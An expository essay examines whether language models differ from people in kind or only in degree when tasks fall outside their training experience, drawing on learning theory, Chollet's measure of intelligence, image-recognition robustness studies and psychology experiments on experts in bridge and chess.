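# Language models and people on unfamiliar tasks, and whether they differ in kind or in degree

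## What the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It then picks one, appends it and repeats the step to produce an answer, a story or a piece of software. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. People use them for translation, programming and mathematics. Researchers disagree about what happens when a task is unlike the text a model learned from. Critics hold that the models then fail in a way that people do not. Others reply that every intelligence, including human intelligence, does worse on unfamiliar tasks and improves with experience, so models and people differ only in degree.

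### Training and the training distribution

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A training program compares each prediction with the word that came next and shifts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. In Scarfe's interview with him, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (2026), Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, explained why such a simple exercise can teach so much. He hypothesised that good prediction forces the network to build layers of abstraction. For example, a sentence might mention something that the US president of 1956 vetoed and break off just before his name. To complete it well, a model needs the name and some representation of presidents, of leaders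 and of groups that have leaders.

His own early system, ULMFiT, learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, then the next word of film reviews, and finally to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The last two steps are fine-tuning, the next stage of training, which changes a model's weights using a smaller set of examples. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. They use it to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. A model can still improve when its input contains examples or feedback, but this in-context learning lasts only as long as the material stays in the input.

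A system's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appears. For example, a large collection of web text will contain thousands of pancake recipes, most of them made with wheat flour and sized for a family. It will contain fewer for chestnut-flour pancakes, and perhaps none for chestnut-flour pancakes cooked at 4,000 metres for ninety guests. A request for that last recipe is out of distribution, meaning absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. But if the collection did include that recipe, a good answer might show only recall. Researchers who test models worry constantly about contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in the training data.

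### Why the distribution has no sharp edge

A test is usually called in-distribution if its examples are a random sample from the same pool as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* calls this division too broad because it doesn't account for how far a test is from the training examples.

The pancake example shows the difficulty, because chestnut flour, high altitude and large crowds all appear in cookery writing and only their combination is new. A request can also be unusual in its language, its length or the form of answer it requires. A model might cope with a request that is very unusual in one of these ways and fail on one that is only slightly unusual in another.

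The edge of a distribution is harder to find when tasks vary in many ways. Suppose that a task's features vary independently, and that a new task falls inside the usual range on each feature 95% of the time. With ten features, the task falls inside the range on all of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With a hundred features, it does so less than 1% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The features of real tasks are correlated, so the true decline is slower, but nearly every real request is unusual in some respect. A commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, went further and claimed that in a space of many dimensions everything is extrapolation (estimating beyond the known points) rather than interpolation (estimating between them). If that is right, the fact that a task lay outside the distribution cannot by itself explain a failure,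 because the successful tasks lay outside it too.

Another participant in the same discussion objected that anyone can say after a failure that the task must have been unfamiliar to the model, and that this explanation is empty unless it predicts failures in advance. In this commenter's experience, models fail mostly because they lack information about what the user is doing and needs, and they do far better once the user spells it out.

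Two others disagreed about whether a person who learns a new board game at a friend's house is learning out of distribution. One thought so. The other thought the game was well within the distribution, since its pieces and the logic of its rules resemble those of games the player already knows, and proposed a harder case, the move from ordinary board games to *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Old skills help there too, but some only indirectly. Describing along which dimension a task is new, and by how much, is more informative than choosing either label.

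### The claim of a difference in kind

Two learners differ in degree if both do worse on unfamiliar tasks and recover with experience, but by different amounts or at different speeds. They differ in kind if one fails in a way that more experience, data or scale does not fix, or succeeds by a mechanism that cannot work on new cases.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for something like a difference in kind. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he dates his argument to a 1998 paper on multilayer perceptrons, ancestors of today's language models, which failed on simple mathematics and sentence prediction outside their training distribution. He claims that neural networks generalise within their training distribution but that their generalisations tend to break down beyond it. In 1999 he extended the argument to people with an experiment in which seven-month-old infants extrapolated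 in a way that the standard networks of the day could not. He restated the argument in a 2001 book and in essays in 2018 and 2022.

Marcus wrote the post in response to a paper from Apple, whose researchers had found that reasoning models fail on longer versions of classic puzzles. He grants that many people fail on these too, but argues that human error is no excuse, because a general artificial intelligence should combine human adaptiveness with the reliability of a calculator. A model could fall short of that engineering standard while differing from people only in degree. His second argument bears on whether they differ in kind. He says people who fail at such puzzles often run out of memory, and a machine with gigabytes of memory should not have the same excuse. On this view, people and models give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

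Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this obvious. He supported the claim with an analogy rather than a measurement. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so.

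Patel divided the problem into two questions: why models need so much more data than people, and why, regardless of the amount of data, it is so much harder to teach a model what we want. One possible answer is that evolution prepared people in advance. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors depended on for millions of years, but doubts it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He argues that if people learn even these quickly and robustly, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do.

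Sutskever's claim, however, is limited to the present way of training models. He thinks that a machine could learn as people do, takes the existence of people as proof that it is possible, and says he has ideas about the method that he cannot discuss. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a summary from 25 November, the day the interview was released, features his prediction that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. On his view, then, scale would not remove the difference between models and people, though a new method might. He also told Patel that a human being is not a general intelligence in the usual sense, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. As he describes it, people's advantage is more in learning new tasks than in succeeding at them on the first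 attempt.

Howard's version, from March 2026, is the most mathematical. He grants that models are good at combining remembered things in new ways, and that nobody yet knows how far this can go, because the training distribution is so large. He told Scarfe that models cannot extrapolate beyond the training distribution, but a few minutes later he said that this type of mathematical model can do it, "but it won't do it well". He first claimed a difference in kind, but his later statement is compatible with a difference in degree.

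Both statements draw on an analogy with fitting a curve to points. A short polynomial, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, where x is the angle in radians, approximates the sine function from 0 to 90 degrees with an error below 0.005. At 360 degrees the true value is 0 and the polynomial gives about 46.5. Howard contends that language models do the same thing in many dimensions. He reports that several times a day, in research at the edge of what anyone has written down, he sees a model go from very clever to worse than stupid. But the analogy supports him only if the model has learned something like the polynomial. A learner that had found the sine function itself would be right at any angle, yet between 0 and 90 degrees its answers would be hard to distinguish from the polynomial's.

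Howard cited a compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude as evidence of what goes on inside language models. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and Anthropic had presented this one, written in the language Rust, as independent of existing compilers. Howard replied that the training data were full of compilers, and that the new one reproduced a design choice that the creator of a widely used compiler now regards as his own mistake and that nobody else had adopted. Scarfe pointed out that the project also ran tests after each change, so the model could draw on feedback as well as its training data. Howard thought the tests weren't needed to explain the result. The copied mistake is good evidence that the model borrowed, but weaker evidence that it differs from human programmers, since they borrow too.

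### The reply: a difference of degree

Much of the reply comes from commenters on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, who reason mostly from experience and general principles. One argues that people also do poorly outside their own training distributions, and that we overlook this because those distributions vary so much from person to person. As evidence, the commenter cites simultaneous discovery, in which a problem may stay open for years before three groups solve it almost at once. On this account, the solution needed perhaps five ideas. When only three were known, the problem was nearly hopeless because someone had to invent the other two and see how all five fit together. Once all five had been published, researchers only had to combine them.

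People therefore move into unfamiliar subjects slowly, in small steps, using what they learn in each step to take the next. The same commenter sees the scientific method as this process, and infers that a model will look bad at discovery if it cannot keep what it learns and works for hours where a scientist has months. These reasons are unrelated to extrapolation itself. If the usual training procedure approximates ideal statistical learning, as some researchers conjecture, then differences between models and people must come from the starting assumptions, the data, the order in which the data is presented, the quality of the approximation or the architecture. The critics could still be right under this conjecture, because an architectural limit that made some tasks nearly impossible would be a difference in kind.

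*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), also from LessWrong, argues that people tend to expect any system to make the generalisations people find easy, and to discount those people can't make. For example, hardly anyone can play seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in their head without long training or tools, even though the rules are simple, but few people count this against human intelligence. Tests chosen this way would make human reasoning look more general than it is. The essay treats the generality of models as a matter of degree, but also reports the opposite view of the researcher François Chollet, who held at the time that models only match new problems against the vast number they have seen, and that scaling would not change this.

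In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter denies that there is a hard boundary between filling in blanks and real intelligence. The commenter argues that anything other than a lookup table applies some procedure to new cases, and that even changing the tense of a memorised sentence is invention on a tiny scale. In the commenter's view, models cannot yet extrapolate as far as some people, but they can extrapolate further than they used to. A different participant calls a fundamental human advantage in extrapolation an untested assumption, which might be true, false, or true of present models but not of those in 2028. Weak spatial reasoning, for instance, could come from too little depth in the network, too few examples, training on text alone or the lack of the brain's inherited wiring, and a poor score is not enough to identify the cause. The assumption of a shared mechanism calls for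 the same caution, since nobody in the discussion had tested it either.

Advocates of the reply also cite a recurring pattern, noted in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, in which critics name something they say models can never do and the next version does it. The pattern is real, but its meaning is uncertain because, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, developers study where models fail and then train them on those tasks. Performance can rise because the model extrapolates further or because its training data has expanded to include the test. Another commenter, who had said that everything is extrapolation, noted that people built language, mathematics and industry from nothing, with no outside party to supply new training data. That is a serious point for the critics, although it compares one model with billions of people over thousands of years.

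### Three separate questions

The participants often talk past one another because the dispute runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is how much performance drops when a task becomes unfamiliar. Researchers can express this as retained performance, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains when moving from familiar to unfamiliar tasks. The comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter because people given a pencil and an hour may do very differently from people given neither. Marcus and Howard mainly discuss this drop. A larger drop for models would not show a difference in kind unless it also persisted despite more experience, data and scale.

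A learner that fails at first may still recover quickly, and Sutskever's complaint is mainly about the speed of recovery. The relevant measure is skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains per unit of experience, given what it knew at the start. A model's efficiency may depend on whether it learns in context or through fine-tuning, and on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and feedback during a test. One participant in the LessWrong discussion built a small private test in which a model first experimented with unfamiliar tools and then had to use them to turn one pattern into another. The participant reported that differences in the harness accounted for nearly all the differences in performance.

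The remaining question is whether people and models succeed by the same mechanism. Scores alone are poor evidence of this. A person and a model may both answer every familiar question correctly, the person by a rule and the model by something like the polynomial, or the other way round, since people memorise too. Their scores may also differ widely even though they use similar methods, as a novice's and an expert's do. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites a mathematical result that the design of current models permits general reasoning when they write out intermediate steps, but adds that training on next-word prediction doesn't necessarily produce it. To find out whether it does in a given case, researchers have to change the task and see which errors appear, or examine the network itself.

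## What would show a difference in kind

Laid out in steps, the reply that every intelligence does worse on unfamiliar tasks comes to this:

1. How well a learner does on a task depends on its experience and on the assumptions it started with.
2. Experience and starting assumptions fit unfamiliar tasks less well than familiar ones, so every learner does worse on unfamiliar tasks.
3. People and language models are both learners, so both do worse on unfamiliar tasks.
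4. Both improve once they have experience of the new task.
5. Therefore people and language models differ only in degree.

Hardly anyone disputes that experience and starting assumptions matter. The claim that every learner must do worse on unfamiliar tasks is doubtful, and so is the argument's final inference. Learning theory can help assess the claim about learners.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, about off-training-set error, the mistakes a learner makes on inputs outside its training examples. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) shows that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms, the number of possible target rules on which the first makes fewer such mistakes equals the number on which the second does.

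For example, suppose there are eight yes-or-no questions and a learner has seen the answers to six. The other two answers can be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two of them and neither right in the last. Averaged over the four cases, it gets one of the two right, the same as guessing by coin flip.

The No Free Lunch result weights every combination of answers equally, but Wolpert (2020) does not claim that they are equally likely in the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* treats the equal weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms without assumptions about the problems they will meet. Wolpert's more general result is that an algorithm's performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every possible target rule. One list describes the algorithm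 and the other gives the probability of each rule in the world, so the algorithm does well to the extent that the two lists are aligned. Recommending a particular algorithm therefore requires an argument that it suits the actual probabilities, not just an observation that they are unequal.

Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing among candidate methods by their accuracy on data held back from training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the method that is least accurate on those data. Over all possible targets, it beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist using anti-cross-validation, and infers that scientists share an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

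The theorem rules out a learner, human or artificial, that extrapolates well whatever the world is like. It does not show that learners do worse as tasks become less familiar, because it contains no measure of familiarity. It treats a new photograph of a cat from the same pool as the training photographs as outside the training set, just like an X-ray of a cat. The theorem would also hold if people beat models on every task anyone will ever meet, provided that models did better on enough other tasks that have no pattern. And because it implies that cross-validation does no better on average than choosing the model that does worst on held-out data, it is much too coarse to tell whether two learners differ in kind.

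### The domain-adaptation bound

Familiarity does enter a later result. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how well a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will do on another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from the email of existing users and now has to serve a new user. With unlimited samples, their bound is:

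target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Any two rules the learner could have learned disagree at some rate on source examples and at some rate on target examples. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs, so it runs from 0 to 2. Researchers can estimate it without knowing any right answers, by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the best such classifier misclassifies 50% of each sample, the divergence is 0, and if it makes no errors, the divergence is 2. An error rate of 40% on each sample gives a divergence of 0.4.

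The last term, λ, is the source error plus the target error of the best joint hypothesis, the rule available to the learner for which that sum is smallest.

The bound follows from three inequalities. The trained classifier's target error is at most the best joint rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target examples. Their disagreement rate on target examples is at most their disagreement rate on source examples plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on source examples is at most the sum of their error rates on those examples.

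If a classifier has a source error of 0.05, a divergence of 0.4 and a λ of 0.02, its target error is at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27. The true figure might be 0.27, but it might also still be 0.05, or even less if the target examples happen to be easy. Swapping source and target in the proof gives a lower bound, but here it is 0.05 − 0.22, which is below zero and so excludes nothing. The theorem allows performance to drop on unfamiliar tasks but doesn't require it to, so it can't establish the universal claim in the second step of the argument, which is an empirical generalisation, and perhaps a good one.

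The bound is more useful for showing where a difference in kind could lie. When λ is large, no rule available to the learner does well on both distributions, and more source data will not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that even a divergence of zero may not be enough for the learner to do well on the new distribution. For example, the new user might receive exactly the same sort of email as everyone else but be a recruiter, who wants the job advertisements that others call spam. Two learners could face the same divergence, but λ could be small for one and large for the other because the second cannot represent a rule that covers both cases.

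The theory also covers practice on the target. If a learner gives a weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, the weighted error it minimises differs from its true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ × divergence + λ). In the example, this bound is 0.22 with no weight on the target, 0.11 with equal weights and 0.022 with a weight of 0.9. But weighting a handful of target examples heavily is risky, because a small sample is noisy.

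None of this transfers directly to language models, because the theorem is about yes-or-no classification and outsiders seldom have the training data needed to estimate a divergence.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if all learners get worse on unfamiliar tasks and better with practice, they may still differ in kind. Suppose one learner knows long multiplication, while another has memorised the products of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and answers any other question with the nearest product on the list. They are equally good on numbers of up to three digits. Both do worse on six-digit numbers, but the first makes some slips in carrying while the second is almost always wrong. Both also improve with practice, the second by adding new products to the list.

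Every premise is true of these two learners, yet they differ in kind. The first needs only more care, while the second succeeds by a mechanism that cannot extend to new cases. There are about a trillion pairs of numbers below a million, and each entry the second learner adds gives the exact answer to only one of them. If we know only that two learners both do worse on unfamiliar tasks, we can't tell whether both are like the first or whether there is one of each.

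The larger drop that critics point to in a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks does not by itself show a difference in kind. Someone who learned long multiplication last week may do terribly on six-digit numbers, yet differs only in degree from someone who has used it for years.

### Retained performance

To compare drops at all, one has to allow for guessing. Retained performance does this:

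retained performance = (unfamiliar accuracy − chance) ÷ (familiar accuracy − chance)

On a test with four options, chance accuracy is 25%. A learner that falls from 95% to 35% retains (35 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25) = 0.14 of its above-chance accuracy. One that falls from 90% to 70% retains (70 − 25) ÷ (90 − 25) = 0.69.

The ratio is weak evidence that the first learner has mostly memorised and the second has mostly understood. A fall from 90% to 70% could mean that every question became somewhat harder, or that the learner did as well as ever on 69% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest. Total failure on one type of question looks much more like a difference in kind than a slight general decline does, but the average score can be the same in both cases.

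The ratio is also insensitive near the top of the scale. A learner whose accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98% has a ratio of 0.97, although it makes twenty times as many errors. Near chance, the ratio is unstable. If accuracy on familiar questions is 30%, a two-point change on the unfamiliar ones moves the ratio by 0.4. More fundamentally, a single measurement does not show whether the unfamiliar questions are harder for everybody, including those who grew up with them, or whether the learner would recover after ten examples or never.

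### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence make up for what the ratio leaves out.

| Test | Would favour a difference in kind | Would favour a difference in degree |
|---|---|---|
| Drop at matched difficulty | The model falls close to chance after small changes, while people keep most of their accuracy | Both decline along similar curves as tasks become less familiar, one more steeply |
| Recovery with practice | The model levels off well below its familiar score, or improves only on close copies of the practice items | Both return to about their familiar scores, even if at very different speeds |
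| Scale and data | Larger models with more data of the same sort do better on familiar tasks but break down at the same point | The point of breakdown moves outwards, or the decline becomes gentler |
| Mechanism | The model relies on a cue or a store of cases that is no help with new ones | Both use procedures that extend to new cases, and go wrong through slips or lack of room to work |

Familiar and unfamiliar tasks are hard to match for difficulty. Subtraction in base 9 is unfamiliar but takes about as many steps as ordinary subtraction, whereas subtracting forty-digit numbers is familiar in form but takes more steps. The cleanest design is to invent two systems of rules, teach one to half of the learners and the other to the rest, and then test each half on the system it has not seen. Any difference in difficulty between the systems then cancels out. Experimenters can do this with people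 and small networks. They can't do it with the largest language models, because training one twice costs too much, so they have to use proxies for difficulty, such as the number of steps in a solution.

For the recovery curve, both learners get the same practice and feedback, and the experimenter plots accuracy against the number of examples. If a person needs 20 examples to recover and a model needs 2,000, that would support Sutskever's complaint about efficiency, but it is still a difference in degree. A plateau would be stronger evidence of a difference in kind, provided that the experimenter has tried more than one way of learning, since a model that stalls in context may go on improving with fine-tuning. Slow progress can also look like a plateau, so the experimenter should decide in advance how much practice is enough.

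Results from training on more data are easy to misread if nobody knows whether the added data include the test task. To separate better generalisation from wider coverage, researchers can enlarge the training set once with more examples of the same kinds and once with examples of new kinds.

Evidence about mechanism can show that a system relies on the wrong cue. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?*, give the example of a network that recognises cows because they usually appear against something green. It will score well until it is shown a cow on a beach. But they also conclude that people and artificial systems share the same basic mechanisms. Both apply simple rules, compare new cases with remembered ones, and can apply abstract rules. Networks are biased towards comparison with remembered cases,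 while people tend to begin with a rule and rely more on remembered cases as they see more of them. So even a real difference in mechanism may be a difference in how much each learner relies on each method. Such a difference may also be harmless, just as several methods of long division all work for any number.

The tests will not always agree. A convincing case for a difference in kind would need a failure that persists despite both practice and scale, and a mechanism that explains why it persists. Full recovery on varied new items would be strong evidence against a difference in kind, however large the original drop.

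### Chollet's account of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can increase a system's skill without improving its ability to generalise, either by programming in the solution or by supplying so many examples that almost every case closely resembles one of them. For example, a lookup table that returns the answer stored for the most similar known case will perform better as developers add entries, but its ability to generalise will not improve.

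His definition depends on five quantities:

- The **scope** is the range of tasks over which one measures intelligence.
- **Skill** is the level of performance that the system reaches on a task.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far a good solution to the task goes beyond what the training examples reveal.
- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already has at the start.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while it learns.

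Leaving out his weights for the value of tasks and for different possible courses of training, the formula has this form:

intelligence = average over the scope of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Chollet defines the last three quantities using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Generalisation difficulty, for example, is the share of the shortest adequate solution left to write once one has the shortest program that does best on the training cases. If that program already solves the whole task, the difficulty is zero, and a system earns no credit for solving it.

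Suppose two systems reach the same skill, set at 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both have priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. The second needs 0.8 and scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. They would score the same on a test of final skill. Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no procedure can compute algorithmic complexity in general. The formula is useful mainly as a list of what a test must control.

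The measure also helps with the question of how to count pretraining. We can treat the text a language model learned from as experience, if the measurement starts with the untrained network, or as part of the model's priors, if it starts with the finished model. The same choice arises for people with evolution and childhood. Experience and priors both go into the denominator, so knowledge acquired before the test counts against the learner either way.

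Besides this continuous measure, Chollet distinguishes levels of generalisation. The lowest level covers programs that do not generalise at all, such as one that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions. Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples from a known distribution within a known task. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide family of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have this ability. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle wholly new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before, and Chollet credits people with it.

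He does not think people are universal learners, however. They are good at finding a short route through a scatter of points by eye but bad at finding the longest one, although the two puzzles look almost the same. Human intelligence is suited to some problems and not others, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests.

Chollet's framework allows for differences in both degree and kind. A difference in efficiency between two systems at the same level is one of degree, however large it is. But the lookup table stays at the local level no matter how much data it receives, so it differs in kind from a system that can reach a higher level. In 2019 Chollet also published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only the knowledge that people have almost from birth.

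Some readers doubt that efficient learning is all there is to intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, one speaker says that the broad everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, though it is hard to deny that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence. Another speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The dispute about language models can continue without an answer to this question, because a difference in how fast or how far two learners acquire skills is worth knowing about whatever it is called.

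### A precedent in image recognition

Vision researchers have already run versions of these tests on programs that name the object in a photograph. Their standard collection is ImageNet, and they built several new test sets to see how well programs trained on it handle other images. According to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), ImageNet-V2 reproduces the original test set as closely as possible, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, paintings and drawings of the same objects, and ImageNet-A contains the photographs that one widely used network most often misclassified.

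Even the mildest change lowered the networks' accuracy. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), all 315 networks scored lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original ImageNet, by roughly 6% to 14%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Shankar and others in which people seemed unaffected, with about equal accuracy on the two sets.

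Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether any method of training made networks more like people in this respect. Comparing raw scores on the new set would not do, because a network that is better on the original photographs is usually better on the new ones as well. They therefore plotted each network's accuracy on the new set against its accuracy on the original and fitted a curve to the ordinary networks. A network's effective robustness is the height by which it exceeds that curve:

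effective robustness = accuracy on the new set − accuracy predicted from the original set

Suppose the curve predicts that networks scoring 80% on the original set will score 68% on the new one. If one of these networks scores 74% on the new set, its effective robustness is 6 points. Across 204 networks, few of the techniques meant to improve robustness had much effect. A person who does equally well on both sets would be far above the curve.

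More data of the same kind did not help either. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report earlier work by Miller and others, who removed training images at random. The networks became less accurate on both sets, but their scores stayed on the same curve. At this point, the tests above would have given some reason to suspect a difference in kind, because every network's accuracy dropped from one set to the other while people's did not, and the relation between the two scores stayed the same as the training set grew.

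CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and captions collected from across the web. It was much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images than expected from the trend among earlier models. Fang and colleagues traced this advantage to the variety of its training images and found that the captions, the training method and the number of images contributed little or nothing.

In the same year, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) compared networks with people directly, using 85,120 judgements by 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The networks had learned from between one million and one billion images, and the best of them now did better than the people on most of the sets. But the people saw each image only briefly, so the result concerns human vision at a glance. The networks still made different mistakes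 from people, though in many cases their mistakes became more like people's when the training set was ten to a thousand times larger.

Within a few years, broader data closed a gap in accuracy that had looked fundamental. The evidence on mechanism was less favourable to the networks. The size of the original gap is also uncertain. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* attributes much of the drop on ImageNet-V2 to scoring. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual score accepts only one label per photograph. The drop shrank noticeably when any valid label counted as correct.

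ImageNet's photographs include hardly any sketches, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many. A critic could fairly object that CLIP passed because sketches were no longer unfamiliar to it. A defender could answer that people have seen plenty of sketches too. Settling the dispute would require knowing what was in CLIP's training data.

### Conditions for a fair test

In a fair test, researchers therefore decide what counts as novel before anyone knows the result. If the training data are open, they can count how often each kind of task occurs. Otherwise, they can invent rules after training has ended, or draw them at random from a set too large for anyone to have covered. They should also say in what respect the task is new. Chollet adds that the task should be new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who know the task in advance can build part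 of the solution into the system.

Choosing test items because models fail on them violates this condition. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 networks averaged 72% accuracy on all of ImageNet-V2 but only 23% on images that a strict screen had selected because other networks got them wrong. Many of those images were mislabeled, and accuracy on the ones with verified labels was 45%. Label errors therefore caused close to half of the apparent drop, and some of the rest was inevitable given how the images were selected.

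Contamination has to be ruled out separately, because a task that is rare in the training data may still occur there once, with its solution. It helps to keep the test private, write new items for each round and, where possible, search the training data for close copies. Thalmann and Schulz point out that the same problem arises with people, since no experimenter knows everything a participant has encountered before. Psychologists have long used artificial objects for this reason. Thalmann and Schulz also recommend that researchers define the ability they want to measure and then test it with tasks from several domains, so that the result does not depend on one task happening to match a learner's past experience.

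People and models should get the same instructions, examples, feedback, tools and scoring, and time limits that serve the same purpose. Comparing models with specialists tests something different from comparing them with passers-by. Chollet wants experimenters to state what prior knowledge a test assumes and to limit practice to an amount a person could manage. Without that limit, a developer can replace learning with a large volume of examples.

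The main reason to decide which tasks count as new before testing a model is that the claim that models fail outside their training distribution can otherwise become impossible to refute. Suppose a model solves a problem that looked new, and a critic who holds this view replies that the problem must have been familiar, with no evidence except the model's success. The critic is then using "outside the distribution" to mean "whatever the model cannot do". The claim now means only that models fail on the tasks they fail on, which is true but which no experiment could count against.

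Some evidence that a task was familiar does not depend on the model's success at it. When Howard explained away the compiler that Claude had written, he could point to an eccentric design choice it shared with one existing compiler. Anyone can check that similarity, and it would have been a reason to suspect borrowing even if the compiler had not worked.

Defenders can make their position untestable too. If they attribute every lasting failure to a lack of data or scale, but never say how much more the model needs, then no failure could reveal a difference in kind. Each side can avoid this by making a specific prediction beforehand that could turn out to be wrong. A critic might predict that after 200 worked examples of arithmetic under an invented rule, a given model will retain less than 0.3 of its ordinary accuracy on new problems, while people given the same examples will retain more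 than 0.8. A defender might predict that the model will pass 0.8 within 2,000 examples.

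## How people perform when the task changes

Predicting that people will keep 80% of their accuracy under a new rule requires evidence about people, which psychologists have been collecting since the 1940s. Much of it concerns experts, who have the most experience with the original task and whose performance can fall the most when it changes.

### Experts under new rules

Bridge is a card game for two pairs of players. They first bid on how many of the thirteen rounds, called tricks, their pair will try to win. They then play the tricks, and the winner of each plays first in the next. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. In the best-known of the deeper changes, whoever played the lowest card, rather than the winner, started the next trick, although *Expertise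 as mental set*, a later paper on experts, describes a change to the bidding.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the deep changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while the surface changes gave novices more trouble. The usual explanation is that experts' procedures have become automatic and are hard to suppress. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices, which is compatible with their having more trouble with the deep changes. If experts fell from 90 points to 70 and novices from 50 to 40, the experts would lose twice as many points but keep about the same share of their score (78% against 80%) and remain far ahead.

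Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a fair objection to the claim that expertise makes people rigid. It matters less here, because the question is how well people's skill holds up when the task differs from the one they practised.

*Expertise as mental set* cites an experiment in which tax accountants read about a new law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and were then less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Not all such findings have replicated. One study found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found that people with more experience of handling liquids were better at it.

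### Chess positions without the usual patterns

A chess master who looks at a position from a game for five seconds can put nearly all the pieces back from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied this ability in three players, from a master to a novice. According to Simon (1973), players one rank below master typically replaced about 72% of the pieces, good amateurs about half, and novices about a third, or eight pieces. When the experimenters scattered the same pieces at random, players at every level replaced only three or four on average.

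If eight pieces are a third of the total, there were about 24 on the board. Ignoring the few pieces a player would place correctly by luck, the players just below master fell from about 17 correct pieces to 3.5, a retained performance of 0.20. The novices fell from 8 to 3.5, a retained performance of 0.44. The stronger players lost more because their advantage came from chunks, familiar groups of pieces remembered as units, and a random board has few of these.

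Strong chess players generally recall random positions better than weaker players do, though their advantage is much smaller than on positions from games. Textbooks long repeated, on thin evidence, that the advantage disappears on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1998) note in *Expert Chess Memory* that Chase and Simon had tested one player at each level and that their master was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1996) found the smaller advantage when they reviewed later experiments in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*. Gobet and Waters also found an effect of skill on randomised boards among 36 players in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*. Even a random board contains a few familiar groups of pieces by accident, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. The advantage is small because there are so few to recognise.

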